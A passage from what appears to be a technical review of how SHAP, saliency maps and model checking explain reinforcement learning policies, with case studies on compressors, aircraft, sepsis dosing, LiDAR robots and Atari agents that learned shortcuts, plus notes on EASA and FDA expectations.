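The saliency and SHAP rankings come from randomly generated states. A working controller keeps the pressure within a narrow band, so inputs that matter in random states may matter much less in daily operation. Suppose a policy's output is $0.5f - p$, where $p$ is now the normalised pressure, with a target of zero. The table shows the mean absolute SHAP values when $f$ and $p$ are independent and each varies uniformly around its average.

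| States | Range of pressure | Range of forecast | Score for pressure | Score for forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | ±0.3 | ±0.5 | 0.15 | 0.125 |
| Normal operation | ±0.02 | ±0.2 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Pressure ranks first in the random states, but in normal operation the forecast's score is five times as high. The policy is the same in both rows. Pressure scores low in normal operation because the controller keeps it steady, as with the bicycle's roll velocity.

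Random sampling can also produce states that never occur in the plant, such as pressure well above the limit with every compressor off and demand at its peak. But it may include rare emergencies that are missing from two quiet weeks of records, so an engineer could calculate separate rankings for random states and for states from normal operation. Bezold and colleagues had about two weeks of measurements at five-second intervals, roughly 240,000 readings, which would have been enough for a ranking based on normal demand. Running the new policy in the simulator on that demand would be better still, because the recorded pressures reflect the old controller's decisions.

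### How much a plausible ranking proves

Bezold and colleagues also computed SHAP values for a 3C3F agent after only five training iterations. The load of compressor 1 ranked first, above pressure and the forecast. They present this as a sign that the agent had not yet learned sensible control, but also say attributions are informative only once a policy performs reasonably well.

Those two positions are hard to combine, because a ranking that exposed a bad policy was informative about that policy. The SHAP values may have been accurate, since an almost untrained network can easily respond most to an irrelevant input. A better reading is that an attribution can correctly describe a policy that has no sensible control logic. The comparison is still weak evidence of how well SHAP detects faults, because it covers one early checkpoint, and a low return would have exposed that agent anyway. Part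 of the odd ranking also persisted in the fully trained 3C3F agent, where compressor 1's load still ranked above the forecast.

The value of a plausible ranking depends on how often faulty policies would produce one too. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

$$\frac{P(\text{sound} \mid \text{plausible})}{P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{plausible})} = \frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{faulty})} \times \frac{P(\text{plausible} \mid \text{sound})}{P(\text{plausible} \mid \text{faulty})}$$

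Suppose 95% of sound policies and 80% of faulty ones rank pressure first. Seeing pressure ranked first then multiplies the odds that the policy is sound by only 1.19, while seeing something else first multiplies them by 0.25. These percentages are invented, but faulty policies may well pass this check often. For example, halving every setpoint leaves the ranking unchanged but could leave the factory short of air. An implausible ranking is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a plausible one is only weak evidence that the policy is sound.

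SHAP and saliency both describe the same network on random states, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Agreement with physical intuition isn't fully independent evidence either. Bezold and colleagues write that the agent learned the pressure limits without having them programmed as hard limits, but the reward penalised high pressure directly, so a strong negative response to high pressure mainly confirms that training worked. It can't reveal a simulator error, such as a wrong tank volume, because the agent learned from that simulator.

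Engineers can also find a physical explanation for almost any score. The fixed-speed compressor tended to have negative SHAP values when it was off, which Bezold and colleagues found counterintuitive. They cautiously suggest that when demand is low, even this compressor's minimum output would be too much. But it is equally plausible that the policy leaves the compressor off to avoid the penalty for another switch. To distinguish these explanations, engineers could check whether the negative scores disappear when demand is high, as they should if low demand is the reason. Writing down such predictions before looking at the plots would make intuition a much stricter test. Even then, a model can be built so that its SHAP values hide its dependence on an input.

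### Saliency around a no-fly zone

An air traffic study shows how easy it is to tell a plausible story about an input that carries no information. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, trained a DQN to steer one simulated aircraft across a grid 40 nautical miles wide, with a circular no-fly zone of radius 5 miles in the middle. At each step the agent turns left by 5 degrees, turns right by 5 degrees or keeps its heading. Its six inputs are the aircraft's two coordinates, its distance from the target, its heading, and the two coordinates of the zone's centre.

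They computed the gradient of the highest Q-value with respect to each input and read it in phases over one successful flight:

- In steps 0–140, both the zone and the target had substantial saliency.
- In steps 150–200, as the aircraft passed the zone, saliency for the zone's coordinates peaked.
- In steps 200–315, the target dominated and saliency for the zone faded.

Mehmeti and colleagues interpret this as the agent shifting its attention from safety to its goal. Reading saliency by phase is a good idea because an average over the whole flight would hide the changes. But in the set-up they describe, the centre of the no-fly zone is always at (20, 20), so its two coordinates act as constants inside the network and give the agent no information. Their gradients show how the Q-value would change if the zone moved, which never happened in training.

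If the background data came from the same flights, SHAP would give both coordinates a score of exactly zero, because replacing 20 with 20 changes nothing. The agent may have learned a fixed detour, which a developer could check by moving the zone. The difference between two Q-values would again be a better target for explaining the choice of a turn than the highest Q-value alone.

### A sepsis policy inside a model checker

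In the compressor study, the rankings looked right and the policy performed well. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) found a policy that performed perfectly on its benchmark but had a worrying ranking. The policy treats sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The benchmark was built from about 17,000 patient records and groups patients into 716 clinical states described by 47 features. In each state, the policy chooses one of five doses of intravenous fluid and one of five doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

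COOL-MC combines feature importance with model checking, which calculates the exact probability of an event in a mathematical model. Once a policy has fixed the action in every state, the probability $x(s)$ of survival from state $s$ satisfies

$$x(s) = \sum_{s'} P\bigl(s' \mid s, \pi(s)\bigr)\, x(s')$$

with $x = 1$ for survival and $x = 0$ for death. In a small example from the paper, one treatment leads to immediate survival with probability 0.3 and to a second state with probability 0.7. The best treatment there saves 80% of patients, so the overall survival probability is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. The tool explores every state the policy can reach and solves these equations for all of them together.

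In the full benchmark, every policy has a survival probability between 0.633 and 0.8751. The trained policy achieved the maximum. Its training helps explain this result. The network first learned to imitate an optimal policy computed by the model checker, and during further training a safety mechanism replaced any suboptimal action with an optimal one.

Gross measured feature importance in two ways. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values across states and records how the policy's actions change. The fluid dose from the previous four hours was the most important feature in 93.4% of states, and every patient passes through at least one of those states. Feature pruning removes an input's connections to the network and recalculates the survival probability, so it measures the effect on outcomes as well as actions. Pruning the previous dose lowered that probability the most. Gross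 concludes that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition, and that it could fail where dose and condition are less closely linked.

This suspicion is reasonable, and the survival probability alone would not have prompted it. But the importance scores have the usual problems with missing values. Cutting an input's connections is the same as always setting it to zero, which means "no fluid given" unless the software rescales the inputs. The network also receives only 716 different sets of readings, so the previous dose may partly serve as a label that identifies them.

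The model checker proves what happens in the model, where this policy performs as well as any other. It can't confirm that the policy would fail on real patients, because the records behind the model contain the same link between dose and condition. The model also reflects treatment between 2001 and 2012, and the benchmark's creators warn against using it to guide medical practice. A developer could investigate the suspicion by changing the recorded previous dose, keeping the patient's condition the same, and recalculating survival.

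Model checking would strengthen the compressor study. The claim that the policy keeps the pressure within its limit is based on one day and a set of test inputs, whereas a checker with a suitable model could calculate the probability that the pressure ever exceeds 8 bar. COOL-MC couldn't check the existing controller without changes, because it requires discrete actions and a policy without memory.

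### What regulators ask of explanations

Aviation regulators are still writing their rules for learned controllers. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first AI proposal in November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that public comments had closed in March and EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to specific areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning and systems that can operate with no human present, with comments open until August 12.

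For a conference in September, EASA (2026) summarised the evidence it expects. The level of explanation should be "fit for the safety and operational context", and users, organisations and authorities should be able to understand a system's purpose, limits, assumptions and outputs. The summary doesn't prescribe an attribution method or a minimum score. EASA lists explanations alongside robustness tests, a safety assessment and monitoring after deployment, and asks whether validation covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. Bezold and colleagues' boundary cases would contribute to that coverage, but a ranking of average importance would add little.

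Britain has no established route for approving reinforcement learning that advises controllers in live airspace, according to the case study *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*. It describes a hypothetical supervised trial over London and what each group involved would need. A controller needs a quick reason for a recommended turn, in operational language. A developer needs to inspect the model's internals, and the regulator needs evidence that links the agent's behaviour to established standards. According to the case study, if the reward leaves out a rare but critical danger, the agent will be consistently wrong in ways that explanations alone are unlikely to reveal. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) provides a framework for building a broader safety argument and demonstrates it on a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without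 a collision.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats some software that advises clinicians as a medical device and exempts the rest. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the current policy. One condition for exemption is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation and don't rely primarily on it, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). FDA recommends that developers meet this condition by disclosing the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and a plain-language account of how they built and validated the algorithm, as Frier Levitt explains. A SHAP plot could help a clinician review a single recommendation, but it contains almost none of that information.

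Time pressure can rule out the exemption even for software that explains its recommendations well. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports FDA's position that software for time-critical decisions might not allow an independent review, although FDA hasn't defined "time-critical". CITI Program lists sepsis alerts among the software that remains a device. A policy that recommends sepsis doses would probably also be a device, so its developer would need to show that it is safe and effective, regardless of its feature importance.

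## A mobile robot with laser range sensing: signs of overfitting to one map

Bezold and colleagues took their sensible-looking attributions as evidence in favour of their controller. Remman and Lekkas had a more mixed result with a small wheeled robot in *Using Shapley Additive Explanations to Explain a Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024). They computed SHAP values for a policy that steers by LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures the distance to the nearest object in many directions. Some scores had an obvious reason, but others made no sense to them, and they suspected that the policy had overfitted, meaning it had memorised its training room instead of learning to avoid obstacles in general.

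### The room and the display

The robot, a TurtleBot3, drives in a simulated room with four outer walls and four columns spaced evenly around the centre. It starts every episode in the middle and must reach a randomly chosen position. The policy's 182 input features are 180 LiDAR distances covering a full circle, plus the distance and direction of the goal. The policy outputs a forward speed and a turning speed, which is negative for right turns. The agent trained for a million steps, always in this room.

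Remman and Lekkas used Deep SHAP, which approximates SHAP values by passing differences from the background data back through the network's layers. Deep SHAP produced about 14.5 explanations per second, while KernelSHAP took more than two seconds per explanation. They compared only the speeds of the two methods, so it is unclear how closely their SHAP values agree. On a map of the LiDAR points, they coloured each point red if its reading raised the output and blue if its reading lowered the output.

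Neighbouring points often had very different colours, which made the map hard to read, so Remman and Lekkas grouped the points with DBSCAN, a clustering method that joins points with enough close neighbours and leaves out isolated ones. They then coloured each cluster by its average SHAP value. De Heuvel, Müller and colleagues (2025) also attach scores to whole objects, and their virtual reality display highlights these objects for people watching a robot.

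Averaging can mislead, because SHAP values are contributions that add up. Suppose 60 beams hit a wall and average 0.01, while 10 beams hit a column and average 0.02. The column gets the deeper colour, even though it contributes 0.2 in total and the wall contributes 0.6. If half of the wall's beams scored +0.05 and half −0.05, the wall would look irrelevant. Remman and Lekkas acknowledge that clustering could hide some of the complexity of the agent's decisions. Colouring by the sum would solve the first problem, but the developer would still need the individual scores to notice that positive and negative values had cancelled out.

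### Sensible columns and noisy walls

When the goal lay beyond a gap between two columns, the left column mostly lowered the turning speed, favoring a turn to the right, and the right column mostly raised it, favoring a turn to the left. This is what one would expect for a robot driving between them. When the goal was behind the robot and a column stood straight ahead, the column lowered the forward speed.

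The scores for the outer walls looked like noise. At the first step of every episode, many readings had large scores with no visible pattern, and the scores could change drastically from one step to the next. Remman and Lekkas argue that if the policy used LiDAR to avoid obstacles, readings from the nearest obstacles would consistently have the largest scores. They also point out that the agent had only been in one room.

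Their hypothesis is plausible because this room offers a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training but isn't what the policy is meant to learn. The distances to the walls reveal the robot's position, and the columns never move, so a policy could steer around a column without using the beams that hit it. That would stop working if someone moved the column.

### Other reasons for the noise

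A policy that heads for open space would depend on distant walls in any room, because a long reading means that the way is clear. Distant walls can also get large scores because their readings are far from average. Suppose a linear policy weights every beam equally, at 0.1 per metre, and the average reading is 1.5 metres. A beam that hits a column 0.5 metres away scores −0.1, while one that hits a wall 3.5 metres away scores +0.2. The wall has the larger score even though the policy has not memorised the map.

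The network's design could explain why neighbouring beams have such different scores. Its first layer slides a 20-beam filter over the scan in steps of five beams, so adjacent beams are multiplied by different weights. Suppose two beams that hit the same wall have weights of +1 and −0.9. If the wall is 2 metres farther away than average, they score +2 and −1.8, although together they contribute only 0.2. The colours would look random even if the policy responded sensibly to the wall as a whole.

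The scores at the first step are especially weak evidence of memorisation. The robot always starts in the middle, so if it also faces the same way each time, its LiDAR readings are nearly identical. That would explain why the same kind of pattern keeps appearing. The large scores may only mean that the starting view is unlike the background data, which the paper doesn't describe.

Impossible inputs may be another source of noise. Deep SHAP approximates marginal fill-in, which mixes beams from different positions into scans that no real room could produce. Remman and Lekkas encountered a similar problem in a follow-up, *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR* (2025), where they searched for changes to a scan that would alter the robot's action. An existing tool that treated the beams as separate features produced scans that looked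 like noise. Their own method places virtual circles and rectangles around the robot and uses ray casting to calculate what each beam would measure.

### Filling in with a causal order

Another way to handle related features is to tell SHAP which ones affect which. Heskes and colleagues introduced causal Shapley values for this purpose in 2020. The payoff of a coalition $K$ is

$$v(K) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(S) \mid do(S_K = s_K)\bigr]$$

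where $f$ is the output being explained. The *do* means that someone forces the known features to take their current values instead of merely observing them. The effects of those features then change too, but their causes don't. Heating a room raises the reading on its thermometer, but holding a match to the thermometer doesn't heat the room.

Remman and Lekkas had tried this earlier with Inga Strümke in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*. Their robot arm moves a lever to a target angle using eight features, which they arranged in a causal order:

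1. the lever's target angle
2. the arm's three joint angles
3. the gripper's opening, and its horizontal and vertical distances from the lever
4. the lever's current angle

As a simplified example of what the order changes, suppose one joint angle determines one distance, and the two are always equal in suitable units. Both have an average of 0 and a current value of 1. The table gives the scores for two policies, each of which outputs the one feature it uses.

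| Policy uses | Fill-in | Score for joint angle | Score for distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | Marginal | 0 | 1 |
| Distance only | Conditional | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Distance only | Causal | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Joint angle only | Marginal | 1 | 0 |
| Joint angle only | Conditional | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Joint angle only | Causal | 1 | 0 |

Causal fill-in gives the joint angle half the credit in the first policy because turning the joint would change the distance, and therefore the output. In the second policy, it gives the distance no credit because changing the distance reading wouldn't turn the joint.

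This pattern could explain why, on the real arm, KernelSHAP favoured the distances while causal SHAP favoured the joint angles. The difference was clearest while the arm was pulling the lever, when the two distances accounted for more than half of the total size of the KernelSHAP scores for three of the four actions. But when the gripper grasped the lever, causal SHAP gave the lever's current angle the lowest score overall, although the arm needs information about the lever's position. The study suggests that some of the angle's credit went to features earlier in the order.

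The software also required a false assumption, that the joint angles affect how far the gripper is open. The comparison covers only three moments and uses human intuition as the standard, so it can't establish which method is more accurate. The two methods also measure different things. Marginal scores help show whether the network uses an input, while causal scores show how the action depends on a joint when everything the joint affects changes with it.

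A causal order wouldn't solve the LiDAR problem. The beams don't affect one another; they are linked by the robot's position in the room, which isn't a feature. Changing one beam therefore leaves the others unchanged, and causal fill-in is the same as marginal fill-in. It would be more useful to treat each column or wall as a single feature and recalculate all the beams by ray casting when that object is missing.

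### Moving the walls

To test the overfitting hypothesis directly, a developer could change the room and watch what the robot does.

| Change to the room | If the policy has memorised the room | If the policy reacts to obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Move a column, keep the walls | Steers around the column's old position | Avoids the column in its new position |
| Move a wall, keep the columns | Misjudges where the columns are | May change its route but still avoids the columns |

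The first changes to the layout should be small. A policy that fails in a much larger room may never have encountered such long readings, so its failure wouldn't show that it used the walls to locate the columns. *End-to-End Crop Row Navigation via LiDAR-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) changed its layouts gradually, testing a policy on crop rows with increasingly sharp and frequent curves. The robot completed fewer rows as they became more complex. The test should also change only the map. *Beyond Specialization* (2026), another study of LiDAR navigation, puts one robot in each scenario so that encounters between robots can't affect the comparison.

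A second agent, trained in many different rooms, should go through the same tests and SHAP analysis. If it avoids obstacles everywhere but its wall scores are just as noisy, the noise isn't a sign of overfitting.

Nobody appears to have run this experiment. Remman and Lekkas proposed training in varied rooms to see whether the SHAP values would become easier to interpret. For the 2025 study they trained a new policy in randomly generated rooms, but they didn't compute its SHAP values or test the old policy there. Remman's NTNU publication list includes another LiDAR paper from 2026, but its title also concerns counterfactual explanations. Overfitting is therefore still a hypothesis, though a likely one because the agent trained in a single room.

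The new policy was trained in many rooms but also responded to obstacles in unexpected ways, which is some evidence against treating strange responses as a sign of memorisation. With a large cardboard box in front of it, the real robot reversed. The search suggested that more obstacles in front would make it drive forward, which Remman and Lekkas found illogical. When they added a small box next to the large one, the robot did start forward, then manoeuvred around both boxes without crashing. The detour also shows that an explanation of one action reveals little about what the robot will do next.

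### Attributions along a road

Single snapshots are a poor way to study scores that change from step to step, so Liessner and colleagues designed their RL-SHAP diagram, the coloured plot of features against distance mentioned earlier, to show a whole drive at once. Their policy controls the acceleration of a simulated car, which has to save energy, drive smoothly and obey speed limits. It observes seven features: the car's speed, its previous acceleration, the current speed limit, the next two limits and the distances to them. The car can detect limits up to 150 metres ahead.

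Each feature has its own row, which is red when the feature increases acceleration, blue when it reduces acceleration, and grey when it has little effect. The action also has a row, so a developer can compare a change in colour with what the car did.

On the test drive, the speed row was red for the first 70 metres, while the car was slow, and faded to grey as the car approached the limit. At about 250 metres the limit rose to 33.3 metres per second, and the row for the current limit turned red. At 270 metres the car was accelerating as hard as it could, with an action of about 1.0. The average action was 0.08 and the current limit contributed +1.45, so the other six features together contributed about −0.53. Around 300 metres, the row for the distance to the next limit turned blue because the car was approaching a lower limit.

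Liessner and colleagues explain that high speeds shown in red would indicate a fault, since the policy would be accelerating more because the car was already going fast. They reported no such fault and concluded that someone who knows about driving could explain the contributions logically.

Liessner and colleagues concluded that the two features for the second upcoming limit seemed less important to the agent because their rows were mostly grey, but the drive could not test the distance feature. It never had two changes of limit within 150 metres, so the distance to the second one stayed at its maximum throughout. The background data came from the same drive, so this feature would have scored zero whatever the policy had learned, like the fixed coordinates of the no-fly zone. A route with two limits close together would show whether the policy ignores the second.

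### A flight controller with a drifting yaw rate

Rebuilding a controller from its SHAP values is a stricter test than checking whether the plots look reasonable. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for the Analysis of Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a controller that flies a simulated Cessna Citation and keeps learning during the flight. An earlier thesis, *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Transparency of Reinforcement Learning*, had found linear relations between the inputs and outputs of a similar controller. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen tested whether these relations held near a stall and at a sideslip angle of 13 degrees, with the aircraft flying partly sideways.

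They chose periods in which the network's weights had almost settled, and computed SHAP values with the weights from the middle of each period. The values again formed nearly straight lines when plotted against the features. They then used the slopes to build a linear controller, gave it the recorded states and compared its commands with the real ones. The ailerons and rudder matched closely, but the elevator didn't near the stall, which showed that the straight lines didn't completely describe the controller. The weights had varied by less than 10% of the largest weight, but this was enough to change the slopes. The match improved when they divided the periods into shorter pieces and ran a separate SHAP analysis on each.

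The sideslip analysis also pointed to a possible fault, because the rudder seemed to respond to the yaw rate (the speed at which the nose swings sideways) in a way that would increase it. The yaw rate grew slowly during the recorded flight. The reward penalised errors in the roll rate and sideslip angle but didn't include the yaw rate, and de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen warn that this could eventually cause problems.

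The missing term in the reward explains the drift better than the rudder's response does. The yaw rate's SHAP values for the rudder were only a few thousandths of a degree, while the rudder was deflected by about 20 degrees, which suggests that the controller barely responded to the yaw rate. The study doesn't report a change to the design. An obvious one to try would be a penalty on unwanted yaw, followed by a longer flight to see whether the drift stops.

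## Atari with planted hints: finding a policy that succeeds for the wrong reason

Remman and Lekkas suspected that their robot had memorised its training room, but they had no known answer to compare the SHAP values with. In a 2017 experiment, described in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul, Dodge and Fern created a known answer by deliberately giving game-playing agents a shortcut. They then checked whether saliency maps would reveal it.

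### Blurring one patch at a time

Their method is a form of perturbation saliency. The agents have one network with two outputs, a policy and an estimate of the return. To measure how much the outputs depend on each part of the screen, the method works as follows:

1. Choose a position $(i,j)$ in the current frame $I_t$.
2. Blur the frame around that position and leave the rest sharp.
3. Run the network on the altered frame and record how far each output moves.
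4. Repeat at every fifth pixel in both directions, then enlarge the grid of scores to the size of the screen.

The network's input is 80 pixels wide and 80 high, so one map takes 256 blurred frames. Each blurred frame is

$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot \bigl(1-M(i,j)\bigr) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j)$$

where $A(I_t)$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame, $M(i,j)$ is a round mask that is strongest at $(i,j)$ and fades out over several pixels, and $\odot$ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The saliency scores for the policy and the value estimate are

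$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac12\bigl\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t})\bigr\rVert^2, \qquad S_V(t,i,j) = \tfrac12\bigl(V^\pi(I_{1:t}) - V^\pi(I'_{1:t})\bigr)^2$$

Here $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with only the last frame blurred, and $\pi_u$ is the list of raw action scores that the network turns into probabilities. If the blur changes the raw scores of two actions from 2 and 0 to 1 and 0.5, the saliency is ½(1² + 0.5²) = 0.625.

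Greydanus and colleagues preferred blurring to gradients because the gradient can point towards a change that means nothing in the game, such as a faint speckle across the screen. Blurring the ball has a clear meaning because it makes the policy less certain where the ball is. A grey square would also hide the ball, but it would add edges and a new colour, and the network might respond to those. The score is roughly the squared slope of the output in the direction of the blur, and they suggest that their maps are easier to read because the score is restricted to that direction. They support this with side-by-side pictures but no measurement.

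The saliency score can misrepresent how much the policy depends on a region. If a blur raises the raw scores of all six actions in Pong by 1, the saliency is 3 even though the action probabilities don't change. Blurring the middle of a large patch of uniform colour changes no pixels, so its saliency is zero even if the policy depends on that colour. The method also blurs only the latest frame, so a network with memory can retain the ball's position from earlier frames.

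### A fault planted on purpose

Greydanus and colleagues planted a shortcut by adding "hint pixels" to the top of every frame. The pixels encoded the action to which a strong expert agent gave the highest probability. One set of agents, called the overfit agents, trained to imitate the expert with these hints on the screen, and the researchers expected them to learn to copy the hints. Control agents were trained the same way, but their hint pixels held random values, so they had to use the game itself. After three million frames, every agent scored at or above the human baseline, and the researchers couldn't tell the two sets apart by watching them play.

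In all three games, the saliency maps highlighted the hint pixels for the overfit agents but not for the control agents. The controls are important because the hints are small, sharp details in an otherwise empty part of the screen, and a method that highlighted any such detail would have highlighted the hints for both sets of agents.

The same paper also uses maps to explain agents that nobody had tampered with, but the evidence there is much weaker. In the driving game Enduro, a poorly performing agent's map highlighted the distant mountains instead of a nearby car, and the researchers presume that the agent was using the mountains to navigate. That explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it. With the planted hints, the researchers knew the answer before they drew the maps, so they could check whether the maps were right.

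The fault was still easy to find, because the hints predicted the right action perfectly and sat well away from anything that matters in the game. The agents also learned by imitation instead of from rewards, and the paper shows example frames but reports no detection rate. Scrambling the hints and measuring how far the score fell would have shown how much each agent's performance depended on them.

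Greydanus and colleagues then asked 31 students at Oregon State University to judge two Breakout agents, one overfit and one control. The students watched ordinary videos first and then the same videos with saliency maps.

| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | Video only | Video with saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Overfit agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

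After seeing the maps, 18 students judged the control agent more robust, up from 11. Before seeing them, 67.7% said the overfit agent mainly used the ball to make its decisions, and afterwards 67.7% said it mainly used the hint pixels. The maps probably helped, but every student saw them second and no group watched the plain videos twice, so part of the improvement could come from a second look. Since 21 students identified the hints but only 18 judged the control agent more robust, at least three saw what the overfit agent was using and didn't conclude that its strategy was fragile.

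### Pong and the opponent's paddle

A shortcut is much harder to recognise when the cue is an object that belongs in the game. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) describes one in Pong, where each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The computer-controlled opponent follows the ball's height with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball was 99.6%, so an agent can place its own paddle using either one.

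Importance maps for PPO and DQN agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, which is what a sensible player would watch. Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible without changing how it played. On a scale from −21 to 21, the PPO agents' average score fell from 16.4 to about the level of random play (−20.7), even though the ball was still visible.

Removing the paddle also makes the screen look unlike anything in training, which alone could hurt the agent's performance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version of the game that avoids this problem. It keeps the opponent visible but freezes it whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, by overwriting the opponent's height in the emulator's memory with its previous value. Performance dropped in this version too. *Architecting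 and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already reported something similar in a home-made Pong. Its agents often won with 21 points against an opponent that always tracked the ball, but did no better than random against a human or an opponent that tracked the ball only part of the time. The paper suggests that the agents may have been using the opponent's paddle as a second indicator of where the ball was.

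The map couldn't have settled this, as a constructed example shows. One policy places its paddle using the ball's height and decides where to aim using the opponent's position. Another places its paddle using the opponent's height and uses the ball only to time the move. Blurring either the ball or the opponent changes both policies' outputs, so the two maps can look the same, although only the second policy fails when the opponent stands still. A saliency map shows where on the screen changes affect the output, but not which property of the object matters or how the policy uses it. The perturbation formula also squares the change in output, which discards its direction.

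Delfosse and colleagues found the shortcut by converting a trained network into a decision tree. Their agents receive a list of objects with positions and distances instead of pixels. In one Pong state, the tree's move depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. The ball flickers on an Atari screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable signal.

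Training agents without the opponent in their list of objects fixed this. These agents scored 17.5 on average, compared with 17.2 for agents that could observe the opponent, and they could play even when it was invisible. So Pong doesn't require knowing the opponent's position, and the earlier collapse came from what those policies had learned.

Greydanus and colleagues had also suspected that their own Pong agent was overfitted to its opponent, but for a different reason. As the ball approached, the saliency map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. They inferred that the ball's path was predictable enough for the agent to win with a fixed series of moves. But the network's memory may already have held the ball's position, and a robust agent could then produce the same map. When they shrank the memory's contents by 1%, the policy changed most just before the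 ball reached the paddle. That fits the memory explanation, although they point out that the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. Playing the agent against a different opponent would have tested for overfitting more directly.

### Using a map to choose the test

Saliency maps are more useful when they lead to a prediction that someone then tests. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) summed the saliency of each object's pixels and tracked the totals through training. Their main method, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes an output's score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. In Breakout, bricks received about 60% of the total saliency for agents trained with DQN or its variant QR-DQN, but about 20% for agents trained with A2C or PPO.

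The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their score during training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above, which covers a similar number of pixels, made no measurable difference to any of them. Return wouldn't have exposed the weakness, because QR-DQN scored about the same as A2C and PPO in the ordinary game. The map highlighted the bricks, which are a legitimate thing to look at in Breakout, and only the recolouring showed that the policy depended on their colour.

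Beylier and colleagues also built a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward. The agents still had some saliency on this ball. To test whether it affected the agents' behaviour, the researchers ran 100 trials in which an agent could reach either ball but not both. Agents mostly went for the rewarded ball but sometimes chose the unrewarded one. Swapping the balls' colours didn't change their preferences.

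Changing a game without consulting a saliency map can also expose fragile policies, but the results are harder to interpret. Blüml and colleagues altered 15 Atari games in ways meant to leave them no harder for people, such as stopping all the traffic in a game about crossing a road. About 130 people practised the originals and then played the altered versions. Average human scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, while IMPALA, the deep learning agent that coped best overall, lost more than half its performance in 10. Blüml and colleagues attribute these failures to shortcuts. That seems likely for many of the games, but a lower score doesn't show which cue the agent relied on, and an agent that has never seen stationary traffic may fail because the situation is new. A saliency map or a readable policy can suggest a narrower change to try.

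### Can people tell what an agent wants?

Working out an agent's goal is harder than noticing something on the screen that doesn't belong there, which is what the students in the 2017 survey had to do. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four DQN agents on Ms. Pac-Man, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for staying alive and one for dying as quickly as possible. They showed 100 online participants a game situation with an explanation of the agent's decision, and asked which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

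| What the explanation showed | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| A video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| The rewards it expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Its next action, described in words | 28.7% |
| A saliency map for its next action | 22.5% |

With the saliency map, participants' most common answer was wrong for all four goals. This may be because a highlighted ghost is equally consistent with an agent that is fleeing from it, hunting it or trying to be caught. Participants still marked 188 of their 400 saliency answers as confident or very confident, and only about 24% of those were correct.

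The study doesn't show that saliency maps are useless to a developer. The participants were members of the public, some of them found the task confusing, and there were no attention checks after the opening questions. Each answer was based on a single situation, whereas a developer could look at hundreds. Every group received an explanation, and the video's advantage may come from simply letting people watch the agent play. Towers and colleagues also didn't test SHAP. A list of signed contributions would at least show whether the ghost made a move more or less likely, but that may not help people identify the agent's goals.

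In two earlier studies, people also answered questions about agents trained with different rewards. Septon and colleagues had them choose the better of two agents, and Huber and colleagues asked which sources of reward mattered most to an agent. According to Towers and colleagues, participants in both studies did poorly on the objective questions despite high confidence.

Most user studies have instead asked people to predict an agent's next action, which can be a poor test of whether they understand the policy. Someone who believes that the Pong agent follows the ball will predict nearly all of its moves correctly, because the ball and the opponent's paddle are almost always at the same height. Those predictions fail only in the modified game, so a study of whether explanations reveal shortcuts should include situations where the shortcut and the intended strategy lead to different actions.

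### A language agent that searches on cue

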